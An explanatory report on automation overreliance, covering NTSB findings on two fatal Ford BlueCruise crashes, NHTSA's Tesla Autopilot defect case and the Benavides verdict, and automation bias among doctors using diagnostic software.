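Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes when the driver does not respond adequately to a hazard. According to the manual, it can detect vehicles at any speed the car can reach, although it may work less well at night. But Ford told the NTSB that, at high speed and in the dark, it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle.

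The Philadelphia car's records support this. Emergency braking required the camera and radar together to reach a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The camera never registered a threat. The combined system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0. In the last 0.2 seconds the car requested a collision warning, but the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it. The 65 mph rule therefore probably made no difference in Philadelphia, because the sensors did not detect the Elantra in time for the cruise control to slow the car. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved this information recorded nothing about the crash.

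A buyer would not have learned of the problem from safety ratings. When Ford built these cars, the main American programmes tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and the European programme at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of them.

A new federal standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, is much more demanding. It requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle completely at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

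### Settings left to the driver

Drivers can use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, although it comes back on whenever they restart the car. Neither driver in the 2024 crashes had switched it off, so this option played no part in them. The NTSB still objected to the option because it removes a safeguard when the driver may be paying less attention.

The speed settings mattered more. Both cars had a feature called Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed-limit signs, checks them against a map and adjusts the cruising speed. Drivers can use BlueCruise without this feature, or set the feature to go up to 20 mph over the limit. BlueCruise itself allows up to 80 mph in hands-free mode and 113 mph in the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

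The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver did not have the feature on, because she was travelling more than 20 mph over the 45 mph limit. It had to infer this from her speed because none of the car's modules records whether the feature is on. The inference also depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, and with that limit the feature would have allowed 75 mph. Whether or not the feature was on, Ford's design let the car cruise hands-free through a work zone at 27 mph over the limit.

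### How the driver monitor works

The camera on the steering column estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, gets the chime only after another three seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more insistent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

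The weakness is that a 0.2-second look at the windscreen normally resets the five-second timer to zero. A driver who repeatedly looks at the central screen for 4.8 seconds and then glances up for 0.2 seconds gets no alert, despite being inattentive 96% of the time. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the San Antonio car, this driver covers about 160 metres during each look at the screen and less than 7 metres during each look at the road.

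A driver can learn very little from a 0.2-second glance at the road, though it may be long enough for the camera to detect where the driver's eyes are pointing. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older ones needed about 0.45 seconds. In another study, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and participants given a brief view missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A stopped car on a quiet highway is probably rarer than that, and it is also less obvious, because the driver has to notice that it is growing larger too quickly to be moving with the traffic.

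### The last half-minute in San Antonio

Ford's monitor recorded the San Antonio driver's gaze for the five seconds before impact.

| Where the driver looked | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

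Each of his looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds. Guidelines from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, recommend that in-car devices not require a driver to look away for longer than that at a time. He was also using the screen for directions, which is part of driving. The danger came from repeating these looks with almost no time between them. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB also cites, people drove manually, and after they looked back at the road, a hazard occasionally appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. When they had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average to respond and had more collisions than after looks of less than 1.1 seconds, when they took 1.5 seconds and had none.

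The monitor had given him two alerts before this, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each meant he had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds. The NTSB adds these periods to the final five seconds and concludes that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This is slightly too high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert must have come before the 30-second period began, but he still looked away for a long time while traveling at 75 mph.

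The second alert complicates the case against the monitor. When it sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver must have looked up soon afterwards, because the system was no longer warning him three seconds later. He would probably have had time to change lanes if he had kept his eyes on the road. Instead he went back to the screen, and he later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, since the alert had stopped as soon as he looked up, and that could easily suggest to a driver that a brief look was enough.

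### What a stricter monitor would do

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets requirements that a car's driver-monitoring system must meet for a top rating. The NTSB compared Ford's system with those requirements.

| | Ford's monitor in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
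| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, because the NTSB cites the October 2025 version of the requirements and the cars were 2022 models, but it does show that a better monitor is feasible. Under those requirements, the driver in the 4.8-second example would get an alert after three seconds. The San Antonio driver would have had his second alert at least two seconds earlier, and looks of 0.4 seconds would not have reset the timer.

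Even under these rules, if a two-second look at the road clears the count of short glances, a driver could repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2, leaving the road unwatched 59% of the time without an alert. A monitor can set a minimum for how often drivers look up, but it cannot detect whether they have understood what they saw.

### The phone in Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, the monitor classified the driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. This may have been wrong. A photograph the monitor took two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her forearms on the steering wheel. She was holding a dark rectangular object that looked like a phone in her left hand, in front of her at the top of the wheel.

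Investigators tested this explanation at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, in November 2024. They put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E, adjusted the seat and steering column to match the photograph, and had him look at various points while they read the monitor's output. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the monitor correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. When he looked at a phone held in that place, upright or sideways, it classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from below, so it could not detect the phone blocking his view.

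The test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in Philadelphia. It shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, but not that she was using one. Her phone records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at impact. Nobody could examine the phone itself for other activity.

The NTSB treats the phone's position as a sign that the driver was avoiding alerts. She had received one 26 seconds before the crash, so this is possible. But people also often hold a phone at the top of the wheel in cars without a monitor, because it lets them look up at the road quickly. If that was her reason, the monitor failed to detect an ordinary habit, and Ford cannot easily say she was trying to defeat the system.

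### What alcohol and speed contributed

The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but the investigators could not say how much it had affected her because they did not know when the sample was taken or how often she used the drug.

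Ford's monitor checked only for distraction. A separate feature detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work during hands-free driving. In 2021 Congress told regulators to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology to prevent drunk driving in all new cars, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

Speeding left less time to react. Given the curve and slope of the road, a driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, or about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45. The car that swerved may have blocked part of that view. A speed of 45 mph would also have been much closer to the conditions in which the emergency braking had done well in tests, and the cruise control's rule for ignoring stationary vehicles would not have applied. The NTSB concluded that at the speed limit, the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to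 make the crash less severe.

The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence that automation makes people inattentive because there are so many other explanations for it. Ford's data indicate that the driver's eyes were already off the road at about 77 mph shortly before she switched BlueCruise on. The San Antonio crash is a better example because that driver was apparently sober, knew the car well and had no previous crashes or moving violations on his Texas record.

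### How attention changes with partial automation

Several field studies that the NTSB reviews found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving, and look away for longer, when partial automation is on. One crash cannot show whether the San Antonio driver would have watched the road more closely if he had been steering. In a four-week field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, Reagan and colleagues compared systems of different generations. Drivers did considerably more unrelated things with a later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same carmaker. Bainbridge's argument about automation would predict this, because the better system gave drivers less to do.

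In 2024 Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, also of the IIHS, reported on regular users of partial automation from three carmakers. In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do things other than drive while the system was on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one make to 52% for another, though all three makes' systems require constant supervision. Those who were more comfortable also reported more non-driving activities. The results are self-reported, and people who want to be distracted may choose the systems that make it easiest, but the gap between makes is large.

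So far, the evidence that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for drivers' inattention is poor. A 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW models with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate for the cars with partial automation. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

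Some engineers have tried to keep drivers involved by making the steering less perfect. If the car lets the driver share the steering and wanders slightly within its lane, the driver notices and stays more engaged. This works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, but BlueCruise customers pay Ford for hands-free driving.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond to stationary vehicles. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, probably by the navigation display, due to overreliance on BlueCruise. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, due to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it.

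In San Antonio, the car's systems were unable to detect and respond to the Honda, which contributed to the crash. The Honda's position in the lane also contributed, and it may have been there because its driver was drunk. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise.

Neither list includes the driver monitor, although the NTSB criticises it at length. The omission is understandable for the Philadelphia crash, where the drunk driver might not have responded to another alert. It is harder to justify for the San Antonio crash, where the monitor classified a distracted driver as attentive while he approached the Honda. The word "inability" also obscures the fact that Ford deliberately designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at that speed.

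The NTSB also ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor, because the San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it for more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood BlueCruise. But he can't have learned about the 65 mph rule from the manual. That does not excuse him, because the manual did tell him to keep his eyes on the road at all times, and doing so would have been enough. He may, however, have known that he had to supervise the car without knowing how badly it needed supervision in this situation.

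Ford had evidence before BlueCruise's launch that some drivers would not keep watching the road. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 show that some drivers in Ford's research misunderstood features, stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, reports that in one early trial, which used General Motors' competing system, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts. Clearer graphics can help a driver who is confused about what the car is doing, but they do little for one who understands the rule and looks away anyway. In the terms of ISO 14971, the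 medical device standard, that behaviour was reasonably foreseeable misuse. The central issue in Tesla's recall and the lawsuits over its Autopilot system is whether such misuse also makes a car defective.

### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB asked Ford to change its driver monitor so that it warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and to set speed tolerances that account for traffic, the road and the system's limits. Both recommendations apply only to new vehicles. The Wall Street Journal reports that more than two million Fords in 2025 alone had BlueCruise or some of its elements.

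The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also asked NHTSA to improve the recording and reporting of crashes, since Ford had learned of the San Antonio collision from an online forum. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds. None of these recommendations is binding.

Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It also pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is fair, but most of the NTSB's criticism was of features that worked as Ford had specified, such as the 0.2-second reset and the 20 mph tolerance.

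NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise after the crashes. Jacobs reports that Ford told the agency its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to develop driver-monitoring performance standards itself, and it presented early research results that November.

Ford also maintains that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". The main problem is that they may not, because the studies suggest that drivers pay less attention when such a system is on. In December 2026 Ford said that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles, as Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Judging safety from that figure would also require a complete count of crashes and the crash rate of similar cars driven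 manually on the same roads.

In the same week, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which will handle interchanges and merges between a highway's on-ramp and off-ramp. Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that drivers will still have to supervise it.

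## Tesla Autopilot: when predictable misuse counts as a defect

Tesla's Autopilot, like BlueCruise, is partial driving automation. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and the driver must supervise both. When drivers have failed to supervise and crashed, Tesla has usually blamed the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA concluded that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable and that Tesla had done too little to prevent it. In August 2025 a Miami jury put two-thirds of the blame for one death on the driver and one-third on Tesla.

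NHTSA's test is whether a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A car can fail this test even if none of its parts break.

### The crashes NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing its path in May 2016. It closed that investigation without identifying a defect trend, but said the closure did not rule out a defect. It began another in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, to examine whether Autopilot was undermining drivers' supervision, according to NHTSA (2024).

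NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how investigators reviewed and sorted 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, they had video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
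| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Beta version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

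NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489, so it did not hold Autopilot responsible for every crash that happened while the system was on. It also left out Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which it is investigating separately.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, the investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In the 135 crashes where the investigators could check what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered in the last second or not at all. One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in 2016. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y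 travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across the road.

NHTSA's analysis shows that Tesla's checks on attention were inadequate, because these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement and still failed to respond to hazards in plain view. NHTSA did not compare these crashes with similar ones in cars without automation, where drivers may also brake late, so the analysis can't show that Autopilot made people less attentive.

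### Why NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, attributed the defect to the fact that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, which made drivers confident in it, but did little to check that they were watching. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla could have narrowed the gap by checking drivers more strictly or by restricting where Autopilot would work.

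NHTSA supported this argument by comparing Tesla with its competitors, and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to steer, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. In the other systems NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from taking any part in the steering.

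Autopilot also led to mode errors. When a driver switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer kept itself in its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. NHTSA blamed both the drivers' disengagement from driving and the design. But these drivers had at least moved the wheel, and some may have been trying to correct the car's path, so "misuse" is a harsh word for what they did.

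The word fits better where drivers used Autopilot on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. But Tesla had built the cars to allow it.

### The name

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Competitors tend to use words such as "assist" and "team". When Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, introduced the system, he said it would change people's perception of the future "quite drastically", but cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention (AgriNews, 2023).

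Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" has some justification, since pilots also have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot, but most drivers are not pilots and may not know this. It is unclear how much the name matters. NHTSA wrote only that it "may" lead drivers to trust the system too much, and cited no experiment that separated the effect of the name from that of the car's behaviour. A driver whose car has steered itself to work every day for a year has a stronger reason to trust it than its name.

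A 2022 California law effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot. The defect it reported in its filing was that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

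The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting that switches off the cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements as the car approaches traffic controls |
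| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs |
| Alerts are too small and too low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of the five changes affected the name, and drivers could still use Autopilot off the highway.

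On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. They included all three types of crash from the investigation, though nobody was hurt. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent mode errors was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla's separate updates to reduce hydroplaning and certain turn-lane collisions were not part of the recall. Fortune (2024) quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, as saying that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

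The 20 crashes are weak evidence of whether the remedy worked, because even a remedy that halved the crash rate would leave some crashes in a fleet of two million cars. Judging it requires knowing how far drivers travelled on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for these distances week by week. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla sent its first response on 1 July 2024 and asked for confidential treatment of all of it, so there is no public version.

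NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or about 99%, by the end of 2025. That is an excellent completion rate, but it measures only how many cars received the software. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated copy of the agency's list, marks the investigation into whether the software works as open, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

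### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

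According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the two people. This suggests that the sensors were not the main problem, though a system can detect a stop sign without being designed to obey it.

Tesla blamed McGee, a defence that had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla at all, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in Benavides were two people standing by the road, and Tesla had given them no warning, whatever it had told McGee about staying attentive.

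Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case without a trial. She refused to do so for the plaintiffs' most important theories, because a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury put the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at about $129 million. Tesla's one-third share came to roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

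The percentages show that an accident can result from both human error and a defect. McGee was negligent because he took his eyes off the road, and Tesla was liable because it should have expected drivers to do this and designed for it. Tesla's share would not have fallen to zero just because McGee's conduct was worse.

NHTSA can find a defect even if every driver in its sample was negligent. It does not divide responsibility for a crash, as a jury does to decide who pays, because a recall is meant to prevent future crashes.

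### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues, in court and elsewhere, that it warned drivers, that the drivers were responsible, and that its cars crash less often with Autopilot on.

Tesla did warn drivers, and McGee had triggered Autopilot's alerts for inattention, according to Marquette Law School. This counts against him, since he knew he had to watch the road. But a carmaker whose system detects inattention also has evidence that its instructions are not working. The drivers in NHTSA's sample crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria, so the alerts did not protect them.

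Tesla is right that McGee was responsible, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault. Tesla has also argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control's braking. That makes his conduct worse and weakens the claim that Autopilot should have stopped the car. It is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' other argument, that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was.

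The crash rates are the hardest part to assess. Tesla usually publishes them as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or a similar explosive safety device fired. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police, so comparing Tesla's figure with a national rate for all police-reported crashes could make Teslas look more than five times safer than they are. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car cannot report one if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

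It is fairer to compare Teslas with Autopilot on to Teslas with it off, because this holds the make of car constant and applies the same definition of a crash to both groups. But Tesla has not adjusted its quarterly Autopilot figures for the type of road, and people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using it will crash once every 3.1 million miles. If 40% of manual miles are on highways, cars without it will crash once every 1.4 million miles. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe as manual driving, even though it made no difference. A proper comparison would also have to account for weather, differences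 between drivers, and people's ability to switch the system off when driving gets difficult.

Raw crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla. Its cars report many crashes automatically, while most competitors wait for customers to make a claim, so Tesla learns of crashes that other companies would miss. NHTSA accepted that reporting methods differ but said this did not fully explain the gap, and that it had examined how the crashes happened instead of relying on counts.

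Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn about the crashes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

Autopilot could prevent more crashes than it causes and still be legally defective if Tesla could have prevented many of the remaining crashes by monitoring drivers better.

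### The appeal

After the verdict, Tesla asked for a new trial or a judgment in its favour, arguing that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

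Much of the argument on appeal concerns the punitive damages. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for this pro-business group says that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This confuses the company's share of the harm with how badly it behaved, which is what punitive damages depend on. A company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of the harm.

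A better argument for Tesla is that NHTSA had looked into Autopilot after the 2016 crash and had not identified a defect trend by the time McGee crashed. This did not show that Autopilot was safe, but it makes it harder to say that Tesla ignored an established danger. Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit has not helped its reputation. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

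Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million. A Florida Senate bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026.

Other briefs address what carmakers owe the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (reported in Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (reported in Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict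 Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

Manufacturers are right that no design can stop every reckless driver, and it would be absurd to require one that did. But looking for a dropped phone is among the most predictable things a driver does. It would be hard to call this "abnormal use", as medical device standards define the term, unless Tesla had already done what it reasonably could to control it through design.

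The plaintiffs maintain that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects led to the crash. In November 2026, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### When NHTSA blames the driver

NHTSA does not treat every predictable error as a defect. In March 2023 someone petitioned the agency to recall all Teslas built since 2013, arguing that their controls differ from those of petrol cars and make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. Like NHTSA in the Autopilot case, the petitioner accepted that drivers make the error and blamed the design for inviting it. NHTSA (2026) denied the petition.

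According to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, NHTSA noted that such controls are common in electric cars and that the Teslas had responded properly to their drivers' inputs. On 4 December 2026 the agency closed another petition, which blamed sudden acceleration on an electronic fault. It found no support for this and concluded that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause.

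The comparison with other carmakers seems to have mattered in both the Autopilot case and the first pedal case. Tesla's checks on drivers were weaker than its competitors', while its pedals worked much like theirs. Other companies' cars help show what is feasible, but if NHTSA relied on this comparison alone, it would miss a design that made the same error likely in every make of car.

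## Doctors who misread or misapply diagnostic software

In experiments, wrong advice from diagnostic software makes doctors considerably less accurate, even though they know far more about their task than most drivers know about Autopilot and can usually check the software's output against the scan or the patient's notes. Yet in large screening studies, radiologists who use AI find more cancers than those who don't.

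### Stroke alerts

A blockage in one of the brain's large arteries is a common cause of stroke, and doctors have little time to treat it. Stroke triage software analyses a patient's brain scan and alerts the stroke team if it detects signs of a blockage, so that a specialist reads the scan sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 243 patients at four stroke centres, in which these alerts, combined with group messaging, let doctors start removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. The researchers did not design the trial to show whether those patients recovered better.

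Some imaging software flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries. The FDA has cleared it only to help doctors decide which scans to read first. The software does not diagnose, and every scan stays in the queue for a specialist. In April 2022 the agency wrote to health care providers because it had information suggesting that some did not know this. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warns against using the software to diagnose patients or relying on it for arteries it was not designed to check. Either misuse could delay or prevent a diagnosis, and the patient could be injured or die.

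In the letter, the FDA told doctors that the software cannot rule out a blockage and that an imaging physician must still interpret every scan, flagged or not. It also told them to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries their product covers, but did not list products or arteries itself. The letter cites no injured patients and does not estimate how common the misuse was, so it shows that the FDA was concerned but does not measure harm. The FDA's July 2023 update added a study of how the software performs in practice and left the advice unchanged.

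Doctors may not find much in public records about how accurate an AI device is or how it could be misused. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's decision summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects. This figure somewhat overstates the gap in reporting, because some of the devices do not detect disease. Only 30 of the 691 summaries mentioned user errors, such as misinterpreting results, as a risk.

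Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* quotes the radiologist Vivek Bansal, who thought any overreliance on the software might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. A doctor waiting for news of a scan can easily take the lack of a phone alert to mean that the scan is clear. The manufacturer could have predicted this, since it sells the product on the promise that doctors will get an alert when something is wrong.

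### What happens to an unflagged scan

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a blockage, using software with a sensitivity of 88%. The software flags 44 of the 50 and misses six. Suppose it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950.

| | Blockage | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 95 | 139 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 855 | 861 |

If a specialist still reads every scan, 44 patients with a blockage get a faster diagnosis. The other six may wait slightly longer than before because 139 scans have moved ahead of theirs, but the specialist will probably find most of their blockages. If the stroke team instead assumes an unflagged scan is clear, the software performs identically, but those six patients may go untreated until they get worse or someone reads their scans.

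Experience is unlikely to correct this habit, because a doctor who assumes that unflagged scans are clear will be right 855 times out of 861 and will miss a blockage only about once in every 143 unflagged scans.

The 88% also applies only to the arteries the manufacturer tested the software on. If ten more patients had blockages in other arteries, the software might miss all ten and still meet its specification.

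### The mammography experiment of 2023

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most cited experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

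| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |
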